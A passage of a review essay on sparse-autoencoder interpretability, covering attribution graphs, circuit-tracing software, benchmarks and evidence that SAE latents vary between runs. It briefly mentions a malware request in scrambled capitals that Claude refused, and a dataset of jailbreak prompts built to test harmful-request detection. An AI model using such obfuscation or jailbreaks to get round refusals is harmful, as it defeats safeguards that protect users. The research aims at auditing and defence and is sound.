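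Researchers can avoid the confusion by keeping old dictionaries online and stating which one they used, or by training new dictionaries in a way that preserves the numbering. McDougall and colleagues initialized the SAEs for the chat models from those for the pretrained models and continued training, so the two sets can be compared directly. If two dictionaries come from separate runs, researchers have to match their latents by the directions they represent, and earlier findings about any latent without a good match don't carry over. Moving from latents to another unit would cause this loss for nearly the whole library.

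### How an attribution graph works

A label suggests when a latent is active, but it doesn't explain how the model got from the prompt to the answer. Ameisen's team at Anthropic developed attribution graphs to explain this. Each graph covers a single prompt. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active latents and the possible next words, and its edges show how strongly one node influences another.

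The first step is to replace every MLP with transcoder latents. SAEs are less suitable here because their latents describe the activations before and after an MLP but not what the MLP does in between. Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. The resulting model is only a rough copy of the original. The best copy of an 18-layer research model predicted the same next word as the original on half of a set of test prompts, after Anthropic had excluded the easy cases.

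To bring the copy closer to the original model, the researchers run the original on the prompt and record the attention weights between each word and the words before it, along with the factors by which the model rescales its activations (a step called normalization). They then hold both fixed. They also add whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. If an MLP's true output is (3, 4) and the latents add up to (2.4, 3.2), the missing part is (0.6, 0.8), which goes into the graph as an error node. With these corrections, the copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

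Holding attention and normalization fixed makes the influence of one latent on another a matter of multiplication:

edge = activation of the source × effective weight from source to target

Take the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", with invented numbers and a residual stream of only two dimensions. On the word "Dallas", a latent for Texas is active at strength 6 and writes in the direction (0.6, 0.8). On the last word, a latent that promotes "Austin" reads the residual stream with the weights (4, 2). The match between writing and reading is

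0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.

Suppose the last word's attention weight on "Dallas" is 0.5, attention passes the direction on unchanged, and normalization divides the result by 4. The effective weight is then 4 × 0.5 ÷ 4 = 0.5, and the edge is 6 × 0.5 = 3.

The edges into a latent add up to its total input. If the "Austin" latent also receives 1.5 from a latent for capital cities, −0.5 from one for another city and 1 from an error node, its input is 3 + 1.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 5. The latent is active if this input exceeds its learned threshold.

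A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the last step is to prune it. The program converts the absolute values of each node's incoming edges into shares of their total. In the example the total is 6, so Texas has a share of one half and the error node one sixth. Shares multiply along a path. If the "Austin" latent has a 40% share of the influence on the answer, Texas has a 20% share through that latent. The default setting keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one edge in 500.

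### Which steps need a sparse dictionary

Fewer steps in circuit tracing depend on a particular unit of analysis than the design suggests. Researchers can hold attention and normalization fixed for a given prompt before choosing a unit. Computing an edge requires each unit to have a reading direction, a writing direction and a single activation value, all of which an ordinary neuron has. Ameisen and colleagues state that their method would also run on neurons and would still produce useful insights. Pruning works on any graph with weighted edges.

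A sparse dictionary is needed to keep the graph readable, because the number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of active units. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, but only 88 were active on an average token. When Ameisen and colleagues compared latents with neurons, after setting weakly active neurons to zero, the latents did substantially better on reconstruction and interpretability. They didn't run a similar comparison with units that aren't single directions, for which an edge would have to be a table of numbers.

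Even Anthropic found sparse latents insufficient on their own. Its researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them, but found none. Larger transcoders also tended to have more specialized latents. The researchers therefore grouped related latents by hand into "supernodes", such as one for several latents that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Most of their simplified diagrams show supernodes. In effect, circuit tracers already use a larger unit than the latent, but they choose it separately for each prompt and have no automatic method that works well enough.

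Fixing the attention pattern also means that the graph can't explain why a model attends to particular tokens. For example, when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph traces the model's prediction of "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attends to that word. The graph's units describe what MLPs compute, and Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which the interesting computation happens in attention, where they had no units.

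### What error nodes can and can't reveal

Error nodes are useful because they show how much is missing from a graph. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a reader can't tell what is missing or what caused it. Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a request written in scrambled capitals, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

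Error nodes give no warning of a wrong division that leaves no error, as with the earlier activation (7, 4), which is both 7 "blue" plus 4 "square" and 4 "blue" plus 5 "blue square". Suppose a later latent reads that activation with the weights (1, 0), so that its input is 7. Here are the edges under each dictionary:

| Dictionary | Edges into the later latent | Total | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" and "square" | 7 from "blue", 0 from "square" | 7 | 0 |
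| "blue" and "blue square" | 4 from "blue", 3 from "blue square" | 7 | 0 |

The graphs disagree about whether anything to do with squares influenced the later latent, and neither has an error node.

Switching a latent off can't decide between the two dictionaries, because each correctly predicts the result of removing its own latent. If we remove "square", the activation becomes (7, 0) and the input stays at 7, as the upper row predicts. If we remove "blue square", the activation becomes (4, 0) and the input falls to 4, as the lower row predicts. Ameisen and colleagues make the same point about their own experiments, where a test of a direct edge is nearly certain to confirm it when attention is held fixed. The informative tests measure effects further along, after the original model's own MLPs have processed the change.

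The results of those tests were mixed. Across 20 prompts, the graph's estimates of how much one latent influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of switching the first latent off. When the researchers changed an activation in both the original model and the copy, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over the following layers. So the latents capture something real about the computation, but the copy still works differently from the model. These tests can provide evidence against a dictionary, which error nodes can't, but they don't show which other units would do better.

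Two sparse dictionaries can also produce different graphs for the same prompt. When the 18-layer model was given the pattern "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven latents that all stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into latents at the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues also saw Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other from layer to layer, and if the model does this, the cross-layer graph hides it.

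### From a method to a package

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced public software for making these graphs, from a project led by participants in its fellowship programme. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe the software in *circuit-tracer*. A user names a model and a set of transcoders, then traces a prompt with one more line of code. People who don't program can trace prompts on Neuronpedia. Lin reported that its users had made almost 5,000 graphs by mid-June.

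The software is more restrictive than the method, requiring a transcoder for every MLP in the model. Hanna and colleagues still hoped to add tracing through neurons, which Anthropic had already done internally. They expect other sparse dictionaries to be fairly easy to add. A researcher has to upload the weights, a file specifying where each transcoder reads and writes, and example texts for every latent in Neuronpedia's format, and may also need to write a function to load the weights.

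Later versions support more models. The first graphs on Neuronpedia used Gemma 2, with transcoders from the first Gemma Scope. By the 2025 paper, there were also transcoders for Llama 3.2 and for Qwen 3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. The package page, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), also lists OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Someone had to train transcoders for each model first, so the added support did not extend to new kinds of unit.

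Wimsatt's idea of entrenchment applies well here because the tools depend on one another. Gemma Scope supplied the transcoders, circuit-tracer uses them to build graphs, and Neuronpedia displays the graphs with labels it made for the same latents. Circuit-tracer runs on TransformerLens by default, but it can use the NNsight library for models that TransformerLens doesn't support. Anyone who replaced the transcoders with a different unit would lose the graphs and labels that depend on them, but TransformerLens and NNsight would still work.

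A careful analysis that took somebody a day is saved partly as a list of index numbers, and it becomes meaningless without the transcoder they refer to. The package stores a raw graph as a `.pt` file, a standard format for the programming library PyTorch, with a large table of the direct effect of every node on every other. After pruning, the package writes a second set of files for the visual interface. When a user labels and groups nodes, the interface records this in the web address, using entries such as `20_15589_9`, which means layer 20, latent 15589, word position 9. To change a latent, a user gives the layer, position, latent and new value, so (8, 3, 3829, 5.0) sets latent 3829 of layer 8 to 5 at position 3.

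The format for sharing graphs is more flexible than the code that makes them. Neuronpedia accepts graphs from other programs, models and transcoders if the files match a published template based on Anthropic's original formats. Lin's examples include a graph of GPT-2 Small from the company Goodfire and one of a four-layer model from the research group EleutherAI. A graph of neurons would probably fit too, since it also consists of numbered nodes and weighted edges. Researchers who changed units might therefore be able to keep the interface and replace only what produces the graphs.

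### Could a method without latents enter SAEBench?

Benchmarks could have a stronger effect than software, because researchers tend to drop a method they can't compare with others. SAEBench, by Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues, appeared in the winter of 2024–25 and runs eight evaluations on an SAE.

| Evaluation | What it measures | Could a method without latents enter? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces an activation | Yes, if it produces a replacement activation |
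| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can use a latent's label to pick out the texts on which it is active | Yes, if it gives a number for each piece of text, as neurons and probes do |
| Sparse probing | How well a classifier can recognize a property from a few selected latents | Partly, since it needs a list of numbers to select from; neurons qualify |
| Feature absorption | Whether a general latent, such as one for words that start with S, fails on some words because a more specific latent has taken over | No, since the fault can arise only among the entries of a dictionary |
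| RAVEL | Whether one can change a single fact about something, such as a city's country, and leave the others alone | Yes; causal subspaces did so in the original benchmark |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether switching off latents for gender stops a classifier from using gender to guess a profession | Yes, if it can remove a property from an activation |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether switching off the latents for one category affects only the classifier for that category | Yes, on the same condition |
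| Unlearning | Whether switching off latents removes dangerous biological knowledge and leaves other knowledge intact | Yes; even retraining the model could compete |

Of SAEBench's eight metrics, only feature absorption depends on a dictionary by definition. The other seven measure things that people would want from any unit, so researchers could change units without rethinking what to test. But the procedures take an SAE, choose some of its latents and read them or switch them off, so anyone who wants to test a causal subspace has to rewrite that part of the test.

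Neurons are easier to enter in an SAE benchmark, because one can treat a layer's activations as the output of an SAE whose encoder and decoder do nothing, and run the tests unchanged. The reconstruction is then perfect, so the loss-recovered score is meaningless unless one also counts the active units. Methods that don't describe an activation as a list of parts can be eligible for a test, but their results can't be shown on the usual plot of accuracy against the number of active latents.

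Fairness is a separate difficulty. If a probe beats an SAE, that may be due to its labelled examples and not to a better unit. This is a good reason to keep supervised methods in their own category, but it is no reason to leave them out, because a safety team that has labels will want to know what works best with them. (High scores also need a comparison with random baselines, some of which pass tests of this kind.)

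### AxBench starts from the task

AxBench, which Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues published in January 2025, instead defines two tasks on which any method can be tested. One is to detect whether a text contains a given concept. The other is to steer a model so that it follows an ordinary instruction and includes the concept in its answer.

To score steering, AxBench has a language model grade each answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it contains the concept, follows the instruction, and is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which gives low grades more weight than an ordinary average does. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 ÷ (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a 0 on any point gives 0 overall, so a method can't score well by making the model repeat the concept endlessly.

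The scoring does not refer to latents. A researcher can increase an SAE latent's activation, add a probe's direction, fine-tune the model or write "mention this concept" in the prompt, and each method receives a score on the same scale. A new unit of analysis could therefore be scored immediately, whatever its form, as long as someone can use it to change the model's answers.

AxBench still depends partly on the existing library, because it takes its concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope latents. This favors SAEs in the comparison, since every concept on the list has a latent that supposedly represents it. AxBench also doesn't test concepts that Gemma Scope's dictionaries missed, so a method that could find them wouldn't score higher for doing so. Replacing the list of concepts would take little effort, however, and the rest of the benchmark would work as before.

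The more serious limitation is that AxBench can't identify the best explanation of a model. A prompt can steer a model very well without revealing anything about what happens inside it. That doesn't matter to someone who wants control. For an auditor looking for hidden behaviour, a win for prompting is no reason to give up on latents, although it removes one argument for them. To compare units as explanations, researchers would need a task that prompting can't solve, such as predicting how a model will behave on inputs unlike any they have tested.

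### Components and assumptions

Some items appear twice in the table below because their methods are more general than the published software. "Directions" includes neurons, since each neuron reads along one direction and writes along another.

| Component | What it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 | A sparse dictionary | The published weights are dictionaries |
| SAELens | A sparse dictionary | It trains and loads SAEs and their relatives |
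| TransformerLens hook points | Neither | Users can split an activation however they like after reading it |
| Neuronpedia: example texts and basic labels | Neither | Any unit with one number per word will do |
| Neuronpedia: promoted output words | Directions | The program has to know what the unit adds to the residual stream |
| Attribution graphs: fixed attention and normalization | Neither | Researchers record both from the original model |
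| Attribution graphs: edges | Directions | Each unit needs one direction to read and one to write |
| Attribution graphs: error nodes | Neither | Any approximation of an MLP's output leaves a remainder |
| Attribution graphs: pruning | Neither | It works on any network of weighted links |
| circuit-tracer | A sparse dictionary | It requires transcoders for every MLP |
| Neuronpedia's format for sharing graphs | Probably neither | It accepts graphs from other methods |
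| SAEBench: feature absorption | A sparse dictionary | The fault exists only in dictionaries |
| SAEBench: the other seven evaluations | A sparse dictionary as published; mostly neither in principle | The code selects latents, but the questions apply more widely |
| AxBench | Neither | Prompting can compete |

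## Evidence that the features are not unique, 2024 to 2026

If SAE latents were the parts that a network computes with, researchers would have little reason to replace them, however many tools depended on them. Some researchers already doubted that they were in 2024, when Google DeepMind released the first Gemma Scope. That year, Lewis Smith published a post arguing against the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that every concept in a network is a direction. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, cite Smith when they explain why the question matters. Some researchers hope to list every feature in a model and then check, for instance, that the model will never lie. That plan assumes that there is one objective way to divide up the model and that SAEs can find it.

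Lucius Bushnaq, another interpretability researcher, has pointed out that the features a network uses need not form a dictionary for its activations. Suppose a network represents animals on a plane, with size along one axis and speed along the other, and puts elephants at (9, 3). One later layer reads off the size, and another checks whether the animal is an elephant. The network then uses "elephant" as a feature, as well as "size" and "speed". But an SAE reconstructs an activation by adding its active latents together. The elephant vector alone gives (9, 3), and 9 of "size" plus 3 of "speed" gives (9, 3) again, so adding all three gives (18, 6). To reconstruct the activation, the SAE has to leave out some of these features or get their strengths wrong.

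Better training can't fix this, because even a perfect SAE's latents have to add up to the model's activations. But the example doesn't show that real language models work this way. Most of the evidence since then has come from experiments on the dictionaries themselves.

### Same data, different random start

A program generates an SAE's initial weights at random from a starting value called a seed. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs that differed only in their seeds. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens, in the same order, at one MLP of the small model Pythia-160M.

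Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers first had to pair up the latents in the two dictionaries. Suppose dictionaries A and B have two latents each, and the cosines between A's latents and B's are as follows.

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

B1 is the closest counterpart of both A1 and A2. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard pairing method, gives every latent its own partner and maximizes the total similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because 0.8 + 0.8 is more than 0.9 + 0.1.

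Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, shared only 30%.

Pooling several training runs doesn't quickly produce a complete list of features. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and that share seemed to be levelling off well above zero as seeds were added. Many of these unmatched latents had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict fairly accurately where the latent would be active. The latent paired with it in a second SAE,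 with a cosine similarity of only 0.10, responded to odd characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might never have learned that a latent like the first was possible.

The 30% figure depends on how researchers train the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with longer training and less with larger dictionaries. SAEs with the original sparsity penalty also overlapped more than those with the newer TopK design. Earlier studies of small, older-style dictionaries on GPT-2 had reported over 90% overlap. So the designs researchers adopted for better reconstruction may have made the latents less reproducible.

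Shared libraries can hide this problem. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had started every SAE in the first Gemma Scope from the same seed. Another group had found matching latents in that library's SAEs for neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think this result probably depended on the shared seed.

However, low overlap doesn't prove that most latents are wrong. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data that had only 80 true features. The dictionaries matched the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, but matched one another at only 0.77. When an SAE has more latents than there are true features, it can approximate the same feature in several good ways, and different runs learned different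 approximations.

This defence probably doesn't apply to language models, which Song and colleagues expect to have more features than an SAE has latents. When they gave SAEs 80 latents for 800 true features, the match with the true features fell to 0.75 and the match between runs fell to 0.60. When latents are this scarce, disagreement between runs is a sign that the dictionaries are missing features.

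### Stitching dictionaries and splitting latents

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. If latents were canonical units, a large enough dictionary would contain all of them, and enlarging it further would change nothing. To compare the dictionaries, the researchers moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a procedure they call stitching.

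Suppose the true activation is (3, 4) and the smaller SAE reconstructs it as (3, 0).

| Latent added from the larger SAE | New reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0) | 16 |
| One that contributes (0, 4) | (3, 4) | 0 |
| One that contributes (3, 0) | (6, 0) | 25 |

Adding the latent for (0, 4) reduces the error, so it holds information that the smaller SAE lacked. Adding the latent for (3, 0) increases the error, because the smaller SAE already had that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Leask and colleagues call the first kind novel latents and the second kind reconstruction latents.

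An SAE with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure", and the closest latent in a 768-latent SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. On text where the "make sure" latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59 and the larger SAE's by 0.29. In all, 657 of the 1,536 latents had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE.

By itself, this is only an argument for larger dictionaries, but larger dictionaries also combine concepts that smaller ones keep separate. Some reconstruction latents each resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

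To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE reconstructs each direction from about four of the 2,304 entries in its own dictionary. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into entries for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The meta-SAE's entries also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size.

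As a check, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It was right 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so the parts don't capture nearly half of what distinguishes one latent from another.

Meta-SAEs are good evidence that many SAE latents can be split further, which is enough to rule out those latents as canonical units. They are weaker evidence about which units the network uses. In Bushnaq's example, the concept "elephant" has parts, but the network still uses it as a whole. A meta-SAE is also an SAE itself, so there is no special reason to treat its latents as the network's real units. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and keep whichever suits the task.

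### Clear latents from an untrained network

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights. By automated scoring, the latents were about as interpretable as those from trained models, which suggests that a latent can have a clear meaning even when the network has learned nothing. Korznikov and colleagues list this result among the documented limitations of SAEs.

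A random network can produce clear latents because its activations still depend on the text. If the word "Paris" always enters a network as the same list of numbers, even random layers will turn it into a recognizable pattern, and an SAE can learn a latent for it. The latent's label then describes the text, not anything the network has learned.

This result and Anthropic's 2023 experiment on shuffled weights suggest that the simplest latents are the least informative. Neither undermines tests of what a latent does, such as switching off Anthropic's Arabic latent.

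### Each design finds some shapes of concept

The features an SAE finds depend on the kind of SAE as well as its size and seed. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out the assumptions built into each design about how a network arranges its concepts.

A latent in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE is active whenever the input's projection onto its direction exceeds a threshold. If three concepts lie at positions 1, 3 and 5 on a line, a latent that is active above 4 detects only the concept at 5, and one with the opposite direction can detect only the concept at 1. No single latent can detect only the concept at 3, because any threshold that includes it also includes the concept at 1 or the one at 5.

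TopK keeps the same number of latents on every input, choosing those with the highest readings, so a latent can be left out even when its own reading is high. This allows more flexible boundaries, but the fixed number suits concepts of equal complexity.

Hindupur and colleagues tested both predictions on artificial data. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 if a latent is active on every example of a concept and on nothing else. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a concept that a straight boundary could separate from the others, but never above 0.5 on a concept that no straight boundary could separate.

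For the second test, the researchers made five clusters of points that varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK explained 80% of the variance within a cluster only when there were more active latents than the cluster had dimensions, so a setting that worked for the 6-dimensional cluster failed on the others.

They also designed SpaDE, in which each latent has a position and responds to activations near it. It scored 1 on both concepts in the first test. On DINOv2, a network that processes images, it had the most selective latents for all ten image classes.

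These experiments show that SAE designs aren't interchangeable, but not how often the difference matters in a language model. Hindupur and colleagues chose artificial data that broke the older designs' assumptions, and considered only concepts that exclude one another. SpaDE itself assumes that concepts lie some distance apart. Still, some real concepts do have awkward shapes. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can describe.

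The first Gemma Scope consists of JumpReLU SAEs. If a concept has a shape that JumpReLU latents can't isolate, every dictionary in the library, whatever its size, will have the same gap, and comparing the dictionaries won't reveal it.

### Partly random SAEs nearly pass the standard tests

Korznikov and colleagues most directly challenged how researchers evaluate SAEs. In their synthetic test, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. They also ran an easier version in which all 3,200 features were equally common, so rare features, which an SAE seldom sees during training, could not explain poor recovery. In that version, the same three designs explained about 67% of the variance, and BatchTopK found a close match for only 3 features, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them.

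An SAE's encoder learns when each latent is active, and its decoder learns which direction the latent adds to the reconstruction. In their experiments on real language models, the researchers trained SAEs in which one of the two stayed random. They reasoned that these SAEs should do much worse than fully trained ones on any test that really measures whether an SAE has found meaningful features.

- In the frozen-decoder version, the directions are random and never change.
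- In the soft-frozen version, each direction can move a little but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- In the frozen-encoder version, the weights that decide when a latent is active are random, and training adjusts only its threshold and its direction.

The main experiments used a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. The averages below cover three BatchTopK runs with about 160 latents active at a time.

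| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing score is the accuracy of the single best latent, and guessing gives 0.5. The editing score comes from RAVEL, which tests whether one fact can be changed without disturbing others. The paper reports automated interpretability scores of 0.87 for its baselines and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

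According to the paper's summary, its baselines "match" trained SAEs, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. This slightly overstates the result, because no single baseline achieved all three scores. The probing score came from the frozen decoder, which did badly at editing, and the editing score came from the soft-frozen decoder, which did less well at probing. Across all the models, layers and designs tested, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

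The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a component of 0.6 in any direction perpendicular to the start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can bring a latent much closer to a real feature than chance would. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which leaves a free component of only 0.31. The editing score fell to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64, so most of the performance remained.

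The editing results from the other two layers they tested, a later layer of Gemma and one in Llama 3 8B, add very little, because every version, including the fully trained SAEs, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. An edit that does nothing scores 0.5, since the score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

The main result is troubling even with these reservations, because a decoder frozen at random directions scored only 0.03 lower than a trained one on a test meant to measure whether individual latents stand for concepts. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will line up with any given concept by chance.

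They also noticed that the directions move little during training. After 5% of the training steps, one JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its latents were still close to their initial directions. This may help explain why SAEs with different seeds learn different dictionaries.

One of the paper's inferences contradicts the rest of its argument. Because partly random TopK SAEs also did well on the real model, the paper concludes that TopK's success on synthetic data doesn't carry over to real activations. But if the standard tests can't detect whether an SAE has found the true features, they can't show that TopK failed to find them, so the paper's results leave open how well TopK does on a real model.

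### What a weak test means for lock-in

Lock-in requires a better alternative that someone can recognize as better. A test that a partly random dictionary nearly passes can't show whether latents are the right units.

If a laboratory invented a unit that corresponded much better to what the network does, it might still score only 0.74 on sparse probing. The fully trained SAEs in the table averaged 0.72, with a standard deviation of 0.026 between runs, so the new unit would look no better than an SAE that scored well by chance. A researcher who stayed with latents on this evidence would be acting reasonably. The whole field could keep an inferior unit this way without anyone being deterred by the difficulty of switching, much as psychiatrists kept diagnoses that their own samples couldn't test.

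These benchmarks would still show a large improvement, and some evidence against latents doesn't depend on them. That evidence includes comparisons between seeds and Google DeepMind's disappointing results on practical tasks.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new SAE design also train the three partly random versions and report how far the new design beats them on each test. This takes little compute, since each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on a single graphics processor. They describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs.

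### Attempts to make latents reproducible

Song and colleagues agree that runs often disagree but argue that this is avoidable. They propose that researchers routinely report a score called PW-MCC, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient. The Hungarian algorithm pairs the latents of two dictionaries, and the score is the average absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. For the two-latent dictionaries above, it is (0.8 + 0.8)/2 = 0.8.

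TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents also reached about 0.80 on Pythia-160M. This figure and the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found on the same model can both be right, because the first is an average cosine and the second is the share of latents that passed a threshold of 0.7. If half the pairs matched perfectly and the other half had a cosine of 0.6, the average would be 0.8 although only half the latents passed. Song and colleagues also used dictionaries half as large, took activations from the residual stream instead of an MLP, and chose the training settings that gave the most agreement. Their improvement is still probably real, since about 83% of their pairs had a cosine of at least 0.58.

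The average hides a large difference between common and rare latents. The most frequently active ones had an average cosine of 0.96 with their partners, and the rarest had 0.51. This is a problem for safety audits that look for rare behaviour, because they need the rare latents to match well.

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement. If two TopK SAEs reconstruct the data perfectly, use exactly k latents each time and meet a condition that rules out ties, they must learn the same dictionary, provided that the data include a rich enough set of examples. The theorem they use guarantees that a set of the following size exists:

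k × (number of ways to choose k latents from the dictionary)²

For 16,384 latents with only two active at a time, that is about 36 quadrillion examples, and real SAEs have many more than two active. A smaller set might be enough in practice, but no one can check whether a given body of text contains it. Song and colleagues therefore treat their results on language models as evidence of approximate agreement, without a guarantee.

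They also warn that agreement between runs doesn't make an explanation faithful to the network. If the sparsity penalty rewards a "blue square" latent, every run may produce one, even when the network represents colour and shape separately.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* points out that two SAEs can describe an activation differently even when they learn the same dictionary, just as one dictionary allowed two exact descriptions of (7, 4). The paper proves that some dictionaries always allow this, so it measures both whether two runs' dictionaries agree and whether the runs use the same latents on the same input.

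It proposes three changes to TopK: letting latents take negative values, penalizing latents that overlap too much when they are likely to be active together, and using an encoder that refines its output in several steps. On the simpler of two artificial data sets, the three changes together raised agreement between dictionaries from 0.61 to 0.999.

On Pythia-160M the changes were less successful. Each SAE used 40 latents per input, and the paper's overlap scores imply that two ordinary TopK runs shared about 23 of them. Allowing negative values raised this to about 31. Adding the other two changes gave the lowest reconstruction error but reduced the overlap to about 22. The paper attributes the failure to training difficulties. This may be correct, but another possible explanation is that real activations lack the structure the theory assumes.

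The four versions scored almost the same on SAEBench's sparse-probing test, between 0.906 and 0.909, although they differed greatly in how consistently they described the same input.

### Stable subspaces and the remaining dispute

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that agreement between training runs can fall sharply when researchers allow too many active latents. They trained TopK SAEs with three seeds on Pythia-70M and called a latent stable if it had a close match in both other runs. About 64% were stable with 64 active latents, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. With 256, most latents were almost never active, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable.

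Lim and colleagues also found that they could predict fairly well, without training a second SAE, which latents would reappear. The best single predictor was how close a latent's direction was to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions reappeared more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what the team had expected.

Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), whose work Lim and colleagues discuss, offer one possible reason. In their account, several latents together can cover a subspace of activation space that reappears in every run, even when the individual latents don't. Suppose one SAE covers a plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another covers it with (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The best pairing gives cosines of 0.6 and 0.6, so neither latent counts as shared, even though both pairs cover the same plane with different axes.

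Lim and colleagues doubt that this explains their stable latents. If a latent were merely matching a nearby direction in the same subspace, the two should often be active on different words. Matched latents were active on nearly the same words, with a typical correlation of 0.90, which is good evidence that the matches are genuine. This evidence doesn't cover the unmatched latents, for which the subspace account would be most useful.

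The dispute is now mostly about how to interpret these unmatched latents. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way, but that there is no universal list of features for it to find. Song and colleagues think better designs and training can remove much of the disagreement between SAEs. Both views fit the results for common latents. For rare ones, researchers can't yet tell whether the SAEs need more data or whether the network has no single set of directions for SAEs to recover.

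How much would have to change depends on which units are stable. Identifiable SAEs are still dictionaries of latents, so existing software could use them with small adjustments once somebody had trained them. If subspaces are the stable units, researchers would need a different kind of library.

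## Changing course, March 2025 to late 2026

By early 2025, researchers had good reasons to doubt that SAE latents are the units a network computes with. But people can keep using units they doubt, as many psychiatrists did with DSM categories. Interpretability researchers' choices over the next twenty months are therefore a test of the lock-in claim. If switching was hard enough to lock the field in, most researchers who accepted the criticism should have kept working with latents, and those who had invested the most in them should have been the slowest to leave.

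### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which built Gemma Scope, had invested more in SAEs than almost anyone. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team described testing whether SAEs were useful for anything people outside interpretability would care about. They chose the task of detecting whether a user of the chat model Gemma 2 9B wants help with something harmful.

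The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some contained jailbreaks, text designed to get past a model's refusals. Others only looked harmful, such as those asking the model to count the words in a dangerous request rather than carry it out. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training set.

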